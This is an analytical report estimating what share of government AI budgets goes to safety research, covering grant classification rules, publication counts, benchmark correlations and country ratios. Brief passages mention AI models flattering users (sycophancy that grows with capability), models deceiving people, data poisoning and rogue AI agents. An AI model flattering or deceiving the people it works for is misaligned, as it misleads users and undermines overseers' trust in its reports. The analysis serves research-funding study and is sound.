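The low and high American totals for fiscal 2026 differ by $50m only because the high total counts DARPA's ANSR programme and NIST's AI work outside CAISI as safety spending. Anyone estimating safety's share of a national budget has to make similar decisions about thousands of grants. An analyst can classify a grant by its stated purpose, its topic, its expected effect, or whether somebody would have funded the work anyway.

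### Four rules

Governments mostly classify grants by stated purpose, because this requires only a programme's own description. In March 2025 the UK institute opened a £5m fund for research on preventing misuse, protecting critical systems and keeping humans in control of AI. By this rule the whole £5m is safety spending. But DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* also gives the research a capability purpose, which is to increase public confidence in AI, "driving up adoption". Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, warn that researchers have an incentive to present capability work as safety work when grantmakers favour safety. Stated purpose is therefore the easiest rule to satisfy by relabelling.

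People who count publications usually classify by topic. They list subjects, such as robustness and alignment, and include any paper mainly about one of them, whatever its stated aim. Two analysts with the same list should get similar answers, which is a big advantage. The weakness is that one subject can contain very different work. Research on robustness might stop a delivery robot from hitting people, or make the robot reliable enough to sell in more cities.

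A funder who wants to reduce risk cares most about a project's expected effect. Ren and colleagues argue for judging safety research by this effect, and want it to produce "differential" progress, which improves safety more than it improves a system's other qualities. But nobody knows a project's effect when the grant is awarded, and reviewers can argue plausibly for opposite predictions.

Under the remaining rule, a grant counts only if the work would not have happened without it. Economists judge research subsidies this way and call the concept additionality. The same reasoning separated AI supercomputers from general chip subsidies. It is the best rule for measuring what public money adds, but it can give odd totals. If an AI company would have paid for a study of how to stop misuse of its models, a public grant for that study counts as zero, even though it is safety research. The rule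 also requires guessing what would have happened without the grant, so it is hard to use for annual statistics.

Suppose a university team wins $1m from a "trustworthy AI" programme to make a language model give fewer wrong answers. The whole $1m counts as safety spending if grants are classified by stated purpose. If they are classified by topic, it counts only if the list of topics includes truthfulness. The other two rules would probably exclude the grant, because the expected effect is mostly a more capable model and AI companies already spend heavily on the same problem.

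### Do ethics, fairness, privacy and cybersecurity belong?

Analysts who classify grants by topic still have to agree on which topics count as safety research. The most detailed public list comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, safety research focuses on making AI systems do what they are intended to do in real use, with few harmful side effects. A paper counts only if this is its main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end of an unrelated paper isn't enough.

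Fairness research counts as safety research under this definition. ETO assumes that the makers of a credit-scoring system don't intend it to discriminate illegally by race, so a system that does has failed, much as a self-driving car fails when it kills someone. Supporters of this view can also point out that biased systems already harm people, while some risks from more advanced AI have yet to appear.

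By contrast, when the British government renamed its own institute, it said in DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It wanted the institute to study the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Someone who accepts that bias is harmful may still want to count research on it separately, because if a government reports fairness and the control of advanced systems as one sum, the sum can rise while spending on control falls. However, the researchers who proposed reserving a third of AI research budgets asked for money for "safety and ethical use", so anyone testing a budget against their target should include ethics and fairness.

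ETO includes research on making a system follow a particular moral theory but excludes arguments about which theory is right. This rule works well for sorting technical papers. A philosopher might object that a system that reliably follows bad values is not safe, and that choosing the values is the harder part.

Privacy research is harder to classify. ETO excludes most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, which it groups with the responsible production of data and other inputs. A medical chatbot that reveals patients' records causes harm, which is a good reason to include research on preventing such leaks. But some privacy techniques let hospitals train a model together without sharing their records. This protects patients and gives developers more training data, so research on these techniques is dual-purpose.

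"Cybersecurity" can mean protecting AI systems from attack or using AI to protect ordinary computers. ETO includes research on malicious inputs to AI systems but excludes AI-based intrusion detection, because network intrusions happen with or without AI. The argument for including both became stronger in October 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. If AI models can find such flaws for attackers, better defences for ordinary computers reduce harm from AI. The counterargument is that governments were paying for cyber defence long before anyone worried about AI, and even a small part of those budgets, if counted as safety research, could make up most of the total.

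A single total would hide which of these subjects were counted as safety research, so it would be best to publish a separate sum for each. Readers could then add up the ones they think belong.

### Safety's share of AI publications

CSET's researchers have applied a definition of AI safety to more papers than anyone could read. One of their tools, the Map of Science, groups papers into research clusters by how they cite one another. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* names the themes of some prominent, fast-growing safety clusters: data poisoning (corrupting the data that a model learns from), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias, and the detection of inputs unlike anything in the training data. Excluding fairness from the definition would remove at least two of these five themes. The clusters give a good idea of what the field contains, but they don't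 directly measure its share of AI research.

To estimate the share, ETO trained a classifier. CSET staff first labelled a set of papers by hand. The team then wrote simple rules, based on keywords and clues such as the year of publication, and kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time when they marked a paper as safety research. It used these rules to label a much larger set of papers, trained the classifier on those rough labels, and checked the results on papers it had set aside. Finally, it ran the classifier on all the English-language AI papers in its database.

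The first estimate was about 30,000 safety papers from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* updated this to about 45,000 papers from 2018 to 2023. Safety research grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, but AI research overall also grew, and safety's share was still about 2%. The joint *Science* paper on extreme AI risks gave a range of 1% to 3%. ETO's figure is in the middle of that range and had already been published, so the range may not be independent evidence.

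The share also varies by country. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* put it at 5% for American authors' AI papers from 2017 to 2021, well above the worldwide estimate. The 5% figure would be more relevant for a comparison with the US budget.

A newer analysis, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), found higher shares at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classed 4.2% of the 55,794 papers accepted there since 2019 as safety research, based on their titles and abstracts. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

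| Source | Papers covered | Period | What counts as safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, first estimate | AI papers in English | 2017–2022 | Broad, including fairness and explainability | About 2% |
| ETO, update | AI papers in English | 2018–2023 | Same | About 2% |
| Semafor, reporting ETO's study | AI papers by American authors | 2017–2021 | Presumably the same | 5% |
| Joint paper in *Science* | AI publications | Published in 2024 | Not tied to one list | 1–3% |
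| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three leading conferences | 2019–2026 | Advanced AI and misalignment | 4.2% |
| Same | Two of the three conferences | 2026 | Same | 8.3% |

The conference analysis defines safety research more narrowly than ETO does, because it puts fairness and explainable AI in separate classes. It still produces a higher share of safety research, so the choice of papers must matter a lot. ETO's database includes a huge amount of applied work that would never appear at these conferences. The conference figures also leave out reports, blog posts and workshop papers, where much safety research first appears.

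Narrowing the definition further to exclude interpretability and "alignment training", which are both partly dual-purpose, would cut safety's share of the conference papers from 4.2% to 2.2%. The two subjects account for 657 and 457, respectively, of the 2,328 safety papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*.

ETO's count of American safety papers also fell when it should have risen. In its second estimate, 30% of about 45,000 safety papers, or roughly 13,500, had American authors. ETO's more recent page, *AI safety*, lists only 11,829 for 2019 to 2024, a period one year later. American output was 66% higher in 2024 than in 2019, so the later period should have had a higher count. ETO probably changed its database, its classifier or the way it matches authors to countries, so a small change in the American share from one edition to the next may not reflect any change in research.

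#### Why 2% of papers is not 2% of the money

Papers differ greatly in cost. A team may need expensive computing to train a new model, while another team finds a flaw in an existing model for the price of a few weeks' work. If p is safety's share of papers and k is the average cost of a safety paper divided by the average cost of any other AI paper, then

spending share = pk / (pk + 1 − p).

If safety papers make up 2% of all papers, they account for 1.0% of spending if they cost half as much as other papers, and 3.9% if they cost twice as much. Nobody has published a good estimate of this cost ratio.

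Many of the papers also involved no public money. Google DeepMind researchers helped write 107 of the conference safety papers, OpenAI researchers 74 and Anthropic researchers 51. Some public safety spending never leads to a paper, especially when an institute keeps its test results secret. Papers also lag behind funding, so a paper published in 2026 may come from a grant awarded in 2022.

Publication counts include research that a list of safety programmes would miss. In 2026, only 150 of 954 conference safety papers were linked to any of the specialist safety organisations and funders that the analysis tracked. Most of the growth in safety papers came from other researchers, many of whom probably work on ordinary university salaries and general research grants.

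### What a small error rate does to a small share

Safety grants are rare, so even an accurate classifier can get their share badly wrong. Two numbers describe a classifier's accuracy. Its sensitivity is the proportion of safety grants it identifies, and its specificity is the proportion of other grants it rejects.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 AI grants are for safety research, a true share of 2%. A classifier with a sensitivity of 80% correctly labels 16 of them. If its specificity is 97%, it also mislabels 3% of the other 980 grants, or about 29, as safety research. It therefore labels about 45 grants as safety research, or 4.5% of the total, which is more than twice the true share. Nearly two-thirds of those 45 grants are not safety research.

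An analyst who knows both error rates can correct the share. If p is the true share, the observed share is

observed = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

The first term is the safety grants that the classifier finds, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for p gives

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, p = (0.0454 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0154 / 0.77 = 0.02, which recovers the true 2%. Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

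The correction works well only if the analyst knows the specificity very precisely. The table starts from the same observed share of 4.54% and varies one error rate at a time.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 3.3% |
| 80% | 97% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 96% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 95% | Below zero |
| 70% | 97% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 97% | 1.8% |

A one-point error in specificity changes the estimated share of safety grants by about 1.3 points, while a ten-point error in sensitivity barely changes it. If the estimate is negative, the assumed specificity is too low, because false positives alone would exceed the observed share. To measure specificity to within half a point, reviewers would have to check thousands of grants that are not safety research, which is tedious and expensive.

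ETO's classifier must be more specific than the one in this example, because with a specificity of 97% it would flag at least 3% of papers even if none were about safety, and it flagged only 2%. ETO does acknowledge some false positives. If the classifier's specificity were 99% and its sensitivity 80%, the true share would be about 1.3%. If 74% of the papers it flags are really safety research, as with the weakest of ETO's labelling rules, and it finds 80% of all safety papers, the true share is about 1.9% (2% × 0.74 / 0.80). These error rates are assumptions, but a true share of between 1% and 2% under ETO's definition seems quite plausible.

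Applying the formula to money also assumes that errors are equally common among large and small grants. One mislabelled grant for a computing centre could be worth more than a hundred correctly labelled grants for university projects, so reviewers should check the largest grants by hand. A classifier trained on papers may also do worse on grant applications, which describe what researchers hope to do.

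### Testing dual-purpose research

Even a perfect topic classifier can't determine whether a safety project mainly makes AI more capable. Ren and colleagues tried to measure this for benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to score models. If the most capable models nearly always score best on a "safety" benchmark, a developer can improve its score by building a bigger model and then present that as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

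They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores in a matrix B, with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then found PC1, the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. A model's capabilities score is its row of B multiplied by those weights:

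capabilities score of model i = (B · PC1)ᵢ.

This one number captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. The researchers then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. This correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical, about zero if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low.

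| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts; used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
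| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves well in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. Some correlations were negative, meaning that those problems got worse as models improved. More capable models contained more knowledge about biological weapons and were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

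The choice of measure can matter more than the subject. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. The Brier score, one measure of calibration, is the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. Its correlation with accuracy was 95.5% among the chat models, compared with only 20.1% for a purer measure, root-mean-square calibration error. The Brier score correlates more strongly because it is the sum of a calibration error and a "refinement" term, which is the average of a(1 − a), where a is the model's actual accuracy at a given level of confidence. Refinement shrinks towards zero as a model gets nearly everything right, so accurate models get good Brier scores even if they are poorly calibrated.

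#### Replies to the safetywashing argument

Defenders of alignment research reply that alignment concerns whether people can direct a system towards a goal, not how much it can do. In an unfamiliar situation, a model might keep all its skills and pursue the wrong goal. Ren and colleagues include this argument in their paper, but answer that existing alignment benchmarks don't capture the danger, since more capable models do better on them. Both points can be true, because a bad benchmark is not evidence against a whole field. A grant to build a better one could be excellent safety research.

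A correlation across models is also different from the effect of a technique on a single model. If a new training method makes a model more honest without making it more knowledgeable, that is a gain in safety, even on a benchmark where bigger models usually do better. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may work properly when researchers compare methods on a single model, but they reply that norms for using a benchmark this way tend to erode once it becomes popular. They may be right about how companies advertise their models, but a grant reviewer can require a team to compare methods on the same model.

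Others might say that safety is valuable even if it comes from greater capability. The best response is that companies already pay for greater capability and would do so without public funding, so public money does more good on problems that will remain, such as sycophancy. The evidence is from 2024 or earlier and covers only 26 chat models, so the numbers for current models could be quite different.

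#### Human-feedback training and interpretability

Research on human-feedback training should not all be classified the same way. In this training, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones they preferred. This makes models less likely to give harmful answers, and it also did much to make chatbots useful enough to sell. The research counts as safety research by topic, because ETO includes alignment with human values and intentions. But much of it is capability research by expected effect, since people prefer knowledgeable and fluent answers, and companies would fund most of it anyway. The case for counting a project as safety research is much stronger if it aims to stop human feedback from teaching models to flatter users, because flattery increases with capability on the Sycophancy benchmark.

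Interpretability is hard to classify for a different reason. Ren and colleagues left it out because it had no well-established benchmarks, so an analyst has to predict its effect without a measured correlation. Understanding how a model reaches its answers could help people discover that it is deceiving them, but it could also help engineers find out why a model is slow or makes mistakes. Several AI companies have interpretability teams, so some of this work, though probably not all, would happen without public money.

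The table applies the four rules to invented grants.

| Grant | Stated purpose | Topic | Expected effect | Funded anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback to make a chatbot more helpful | Safety | Safety | Mostly capability | Probably |
| Stopping human feedback from rewarding flattery | Safety | Safety | Safety | Perhaps partly |
| Interpretability to detect deception | Safety | Safety | Probably safety | Partly |
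| Interpretability to make a model faster | Capability | Could be either | Capability | Probably |

Classifying grants by topic is the best starting point for a national count because other people can check the result. An analyst can then use expected effect to settle cases like those in the first and last rows, and could also give a mixed grant a partial weight instead of counting all or none of it.

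### The British package of October 2026

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced an AI spending package that journalists put at around £600m. The priced items in the HM Treasury release add up to £621m. The release lists £415m of this under "AI Security", and the rest is for British AI companies, public services and local economies.

A narrow definition covers research and testing meant to prevent harm from AI systems themselves. A broad definition adds defences against biological and cyber threats that AI could make worse. Each column below includes either the full amount for an item or none of it.

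| Item | Total (£m) | Narrow (£m) | Broad (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Sovereign AI Fund, including robotics | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Research and development procurement | 60 | 0 | 0 |
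| Local AI partnerships | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| AI Economics Institute | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Advanced Chip Design Academy | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| AI Challenge Prize | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| AI Cyber Security Centre of Excellence, Manchester | Not stated | – | – |
| **Total** | **621** | **120** | **415** |
| **Share of package** | **100%** | **19%** | **67%** |

The biosecurity laboratory accounts for the largest difference. Its scientists will use AI to detect biological threats of any origin, so it doesn't meet the narrow definition, for the same reason that ETO excludes AI-based intrusion detection. The two cyber programmes don't meet it either, because they will use AI to find weaknesses in ordinary systems and defend those systems. All three meet the broad definition, but the "funded anyway" rule would exclude the biological and cyber defence that Britain would have paid for without AI.

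The procurement money will pay for new products in health and social care as well as work on "AI security, assurance and safe adoption". The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* has a similar mix and includes a challenge on testing the security of AI agents. If half of the £60m went to safety, the narrow total would rise to £150m and the broad one to £445m. The £23m for the AI Economics Institute could also be added, because the institute will study AI's effects on jobs. ETO's definition excludes such indirect effects, but someone worried mainly about unemployment might include them.

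Some news reports used a much broader label than either definition. The CNA headline *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* describes the whole package as security funding, including the chip academy and the money for robotics companies. Counting the full $800 million as safety research would overstate the narrow total by a factor of about five.

These percentages are shares of one package of new money, so they don't show safety's share of all British AI spending. The £23m is for three years, but the release gives no period for most of the items, including the biosecurity laboratory.

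The package had grown by the Chancellor's Budget on 28 October. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, techUK, puts it at more than £700m, with £80m for procurement, up from £60m, and a new £60m AI Pathfinder Fund for work across government. If none of the extra money is for safety, the narrow share falls to 17% and the broad share to 59%.

The Budget also included £40m for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit deals with harm from AI systems themselves, so it belongs in the broad total, bringing it to £455m. Its main job seems to be responding to incidents, so it counts as research only if its investigations produce findings that others can use. The same article lists £154m for cyber defences. That probably includes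 some or all of the £130m for the two cyber programmes in the table, so adding it to the broad total could count the same money twice.

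## The ratios that result, country by country

In 2024 the Canadian government allocated about 2% of its AI package to safety, and the Indian government allocated about 0.2%. Each government announced its safety and capabilities spending together, so both figures come from the same source and the same stage of the spending process. For the United States, the UK and the EU, the two figures come from different documents, and the safety share ranges from 0.06% to 21%, depending on the country and on which spending is counted.

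### Canada: about 2%

In April 2024 the Canadian government announced C$2.4bn for AI. A release from the Prime Minister of Canada (2024) lists six items.

| Item | C$m | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for researchers and companies | 2,000 | Capability |
| Start-ups and AI adoption, through regional agencies | 200 | Capability |
| AI projects in small and medium-sized firms | 100 | Capability |
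| Training for workers whose jobs AI may disrupt | 50 | Neither |
| AI safety institute | 50 | Safety |
| Office of the AI and Data Commissioner | 5.1 | Neither |
| Total | 2,405.1 | |

The safety share, S/T, is 50 / 2,405.1, or 2.1%. The safety-to-capability ratio, S/C, is 50 / 2,300, or 2.2%, which means $1 for safety for every $46 for capability. The commissioner's office was meant to enforce a proposed AI law. Counting it as safety spending would raise the safety share to 2.3%, although enforcement isn't research.

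Like the institute's funding, the computing money runs over five years, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Federal Budget 2024*. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute establishment as part of Budget Bill 2024* dates the start of the institute's funding to 2024–25. In November 2024, the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* confirmed the C$50m and described the institute as part of the C$2.4bn.

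The proposed law lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, so the commissioner's office had nothing to enforce. In its November 2025 budget, the government promised C$925.6m over five years for public AI computing, but it had already set aside C$800m of that, presumably in the 2024 package. Adding only the new C$125.6m gives a safety share of 50 / 2,530.7, or 2.0%. Adding the full C$925.6m would give 1.5%, but would probably count C$800m twice.

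The package also leaves out programmes that were already running. According to the Prime Minister of Canada, the federal granting agencies have provided C$936.8m in AI research grants since 2017–18, and one industrial programme has provided C$705.8m in support to AI firms since 2017. Averaged over about seven years, that is C$134m and C$101m a year. If both continued at that rate on top of the package's C$481m a year, the institute's C$10m a year would be 1.4% of the total. Some of the research grants probably paid for safety work, which would make the true share a little higher.

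### India: about 0.2%

The Indian figures come from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer to parliament. The ministry allocated ₹20.46 crore of the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget of ₹10,371.92 crore to "Safe & Trusted AI", a safety share of 0.20%. Computing gets ₹4,563.36 crore, or 44%. Overheads and contingencies get ₹102.69 crore, five times the safety allocation.

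A narrower definition of safety could halve this share. By December 2024 the government had chosen eight projects for the safety allocation. Three are mainly about bias or fairness, and at least one is mainly about privacy. The others include a method for making a model forget part of what it learned and a tool for assessing the risks of large language models. If the projects cost about the same and only half of them count as safety research, the share falls to 0.1%.

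Actual spending is far below these plans. ThePrint reports that the Mission spent ₹256.86 crore in 2025–26 up to December, which brings the total to ₹276.10 crore with the first year's ₹19.24 crore. The government hasn't published spending for each part of the Mission, according to veda.ng, a personal website that cites a parliamentary answer from February 2026, so safety's share of actual spending is unknown. If the government had spent the entire safety allocation by December, safety would have made up 7.4% of the total, but that is very unlikely because the rest of the Mission was so far behind schedule.

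The same parliamentary answer left the planned split unchanged. In early 2026 the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that a second Mission would start within about six months with more money, but gave no amount, according to The New Indian Express' *Govt preparing to launch AI Mission 2.0 after $70 bn investment*. He also spoke of $70bn of investment in computing infrastructure, which must be mostly private money, since the whole Mission is worth only about $1.2bn. Dividing the $70bn by the safety allocation of about $2.5m would give a ratio of 28,000 to 1, compared with about 500 to 1 within the Mission.

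Including chip factories would also greatly reduce the share. In July 2026 the cabinet approved ₹1.27 lakh crore (₹127,000 crore) for a semiconductor programme, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). Adding this brings capability investment on the wide definition to about ₹137,400 crore and lowers the safety share to 0.015%. Most of the programme would not meet the middle definition, because India wants its own supply of chips for many industries.

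### The United States: 0.06% to 3%

For fiscal 2026, Congress provided up to $10m for CAISI and at least $55m for all of NIST's AI work. The president had requested $2,822.8m for federal AI research. CAISI's funding equals up to 0.35% of that request, and NIST's equals at least 1.9%.

These shares are probably too high, because they divide enacted sums by a request. If the fiscal 2026 total ends up 26% above the request, as the fiscal 2025 estimate did, it will be about $3,570m and the shares will fall to 0.28% and 1.5%. CAISI's fiscal 2025 share, 0.24%, does not have this problem, because both its $10m and the $4,191.3m total reflect enacted appropriations.

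NIST's ratios don't have this mismatch in any year, because the National Science and Technology Council reports NIST's AI research in the same tables as the national total. NIST's share was 1.3% in fiscal 2024 (52.2 / 3,911.3), 1.3% in the estimate for fiscal 2025 (55.5 / 4,191.3), and 1.9% in the request for fiscal 2026 (54.1 / 2,822.8). The president requested slightly less AI research money for NIST than it had the year before, but its share rose by almost half because he requested much deeper cuts elsewhere, especially at NIH and NSF.

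The table divides the same $10m and $55m by narrower and wider totals.

| Total | $m | CAISI, $10m | NIST, $55m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI research, fiscal 2026 request | 1,834 | 0.55% | 3.0% |
| All AI research, fiscal 2026 request | 2,823 | 0.35% | 1.9% |
| All AI research, fiscal 2025 estimate | 4,191 | 0.24% | 1.3% |
| AI grants and contracts, 2024 (AI Index) | 5,860 | 0.17% | 0.9% |
| Fiscal 2026 research request plus military autonomy | 16,223 | 0.06% | 0.3% |

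The last row adds the Pentagon's $13.4bn request for autonomy. Leaving out the $9.4bn for aircraft would cut the total to about $6.8bn and raise CAISI's share to 0.15%. The Pentagon's AI research may appear in both requests, but removing the overlap would barely change the result.

Changing what counts as safety research changes the ratio even more. The low and high counts of American safety spending for fiscal 2024, $17.5m and $76m, are 0.4% and 1.9% of that year's $3,911.3m. The $117m count, which adds 5% of NSF's AI research, is 3.0%. The narrowest count includes only the part of CAISI's budget that pays for research in the strict sense, about $3m, which is 0.1% of the fiscal 2026 request.

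### The United Kingdom: 6% to 21%

The AI Security Institute's £66m equals 16.5% of UKRI's £400m a year for AI. The institute's money comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is not part of the £400m, so its share of the combined £466m is 14.2%.

The main missing item is computing. In July 2025 the government said it would spend up to £2bn on public computing by 2030, including the Edinburgh supercomputer and the expansion of the AI Research Resource. Over five years that is up to £400m a year, and including it would cut the institute's share to 7.6% (£66m of £866m). UKRI may pay for some of these machines out of its £1.6bn, in which case the share would fall less.

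The total still excludes AI work elsewhere in UKRI's budget, for which DSIT gives no figure. In the US budget request for fiscal 2026, the AI crosscut, which covers AI work budgeted under other programmes, was worth 54% of core AI spending. If the ratio is the same at UKRI, it spends another £216m a year on AI, and the institute's share falls to 6.1%.

Industrial funding has a smaller effect. The October 2026 package contained £206m for purposes other than AI security, which, spread over three years, would lower the share from 6.1% to 5.7%. But the same package promised the institute £120m, so it would be wrong to count only the industrial part. Counting both parts raises the share.

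| Money counted (£m a year) | Safety | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI's AI funding and the institute | 66 | 466 | 14.2% |
| Plus public computing | 66 | 866 | 7.6% |
| Plus AI work elsewhere in UKRI | 66 | 1,082 | 6.1% |
| Plus the whole October 2026 package | 106 | 1,289 | 8.2% |

The highest British figure, counting only research money, is 21%. It is the most generous estimate of safety spending, £104m a year, divided by a total of £496m. That estimate includes ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and the Alignment Project, so the total must include them too.

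In the most similar calculations for the two countries, CAISI gets 0.55% of core AI research money in the United States, while the British institute gets 14.2% of the nearest British equivalent, a share about 26 times as large. Most of the gap comes from the British institute's larger budget, and the rest from total research funding, which is about three times as large in the United States.

### The EU and Singapore

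The European Commission says it invests about €1bn a year in AI through Horizon Europe and its digital programme. If the AI Office's initial budget was meant to last five years, it averages €9.3m a year, or 0.9% of that investment. Adding the €15m that the Commission offered in 2024 for research on robust and explainable AI brings the share to 2.4%. If the AI Office's budget was meant to last only two years, it would equal 2.3% without the research funding.

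Including InvestAI makes the EU's share much smaller. If governments and EU bodies provide the planned €50bn of public money over five years (the announcement gave no annual figures), total spending rises to about €11bn a year and the AI Office's share falls to 0.08%. Some of the €50bn may come from national governments, whose own safety research is missing from this calculation. Using the €200bn headline figure, which includes private money, would give about 0.02%.

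Singapore has the most usable figures in Asia after India. In its 2024 budget, the government promised more than S$1bn over five years for AI computing, training and industry, or about S$200m a year. Its safety institute gets about S$10m a year under an earlier programme, so safety's share of the combined total is 10 / 210, or 4.8%. Including all of the separate S$10m a year for online trust and safety raises the share to 20 / 220, or 9.1%. South Korea publishes a total for AI, but some of its safety institute's costs are in another body's accounts, so we can't do a similar calculation.

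### How far the assumptions move each result

| | Low | High | Low value | High value | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1.4% | 2.3% | Adds older AI programmes | Package only; commissioner counts as safety | Whether to add the older programmes |
| India | 0.015% | 0.2% | Adds chip programme | Mission only | Whether chip factories count |
| United States | 0.06% | 3.0% | CAISI only; adds military autonomy | Generous count of safety; research only | What counts as safety research |
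| United Kingdom | 6.1% | 21% | Institute only; adds computing and other UKRI work | Generous count of safety; research only | Whether computing counts |
| EU | 0.08% | 2.4% | AI Office only; adds InvestAI | Adds a research call; leaves out InvestAI | Whether InvestAI counts |
| Singapore | 4.8% | 9.1% | Institute only | Adds online safety | Whether online safety counts |

The lowest British value is above the highest values for Canada, India, the United States and the EU, so the UK very probably gives safety a larger share than those four do. The main reason for doubt is that the British total leaves out military AI. But Britain would have to spend about £1.1bn a year on military AI to bring its share down from 6.1% to the highest American value, which also leaves out military purchases. Much of the British institute's budget, however, pays for testing.

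The ranges for Canada, the United States and the EU overlap, so the three can't be ranked from these figures. The American range is by far the widest, with a high value about 50 times the low one. Most of that spread comes from the count of safety spending, which ranges from $10m to $117m.

### Where the published ratios come from

Campaigners and commentators often quote much larger gaps. A 2017 forum post, *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend*, says that AI research gets "something like 100 times as much funding" as AI safety research. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter also posted on a forum, puts capability spending at 1,000 times alignment spending. Neither claim separates public from private money, and the second covers only alignment.

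In 2024, the Center for AI Policy openly mixed public and private money by comparing the budgets of government safety institutes with Stanford's figures for private investment in AI. This comparison could show whether a government's testing is keeping up with its industry, but it doesn't measure the government's own priorities.

The most repeated ratio is 10,000 to 1, which people attribute to Stuart Russell. But Shortform's *AI Expert Warns*, a summary of a podcast interview with the technology critic Tristan Harris, credits Russell with a ratio of 2,000 to 1. That account is third-hand at best, and neither number seems to have a published calculation behind it, so the original source remains unclear.

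In the United States, 10,000 to 1 cannot be the ratio of federal AI research to federal safety spending. Federal AI research totaled $4,191m in fiscal 2025, so that ratio would imply only about $0.4m for safety, and CAISI alone got 24 times as much. A ratio of 2,000 to 1 would imply $2.1m, which is also far too low.

Using private investment gives a ratio much closer to the famous number. Stanford HAI put private investment in American AI at $109.1bn in 2024, when the American institute had $10m, a ratio of 10,900 to 1. The famous number may have come from this comparison, but a worldwide estimate using quite different figures could produce something similar.

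| Money for AI | Safety money | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| US federal AI research, fiscal 2025, $4.19bn | CAISI, $10m | 419 to 1 |
| US research and military autonomy, fiscal 2026 requests, $16.2bn | CAISI, $10m | 1,620 to 1 |
| US private investment, 2024, $109.1bn | CAISI, $10m | 10,900 to 1 |
| US private investment, 2025, $285.9bn | High count of US public safety spending, fiscal 2026, $64m | 4,500 to 1 |
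| US private investment, 2025, $285.9bn | CAISI, $10m | 28,600 to 1 |

The last three ratios include companies' money for AI capabilities but leave out what they spend on safety research. If AI companies spent 1% of the $285.9bn on safety research (a hypothetical share), the final ratio would fall from 28,600:1 to about 100:1.

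## The proposal to reserve one third for safety and ethics

The UK gives safety a larger share of public AI money than the other governments compared above, but even the highest British figure, 21%, is well below the third that many prominent AI researchers have asked for. On 24 October 2023, a week before the first international AI Safety Summit, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. According to Insurance Journal (2023), its authors included a Nobel laureate and three winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science.

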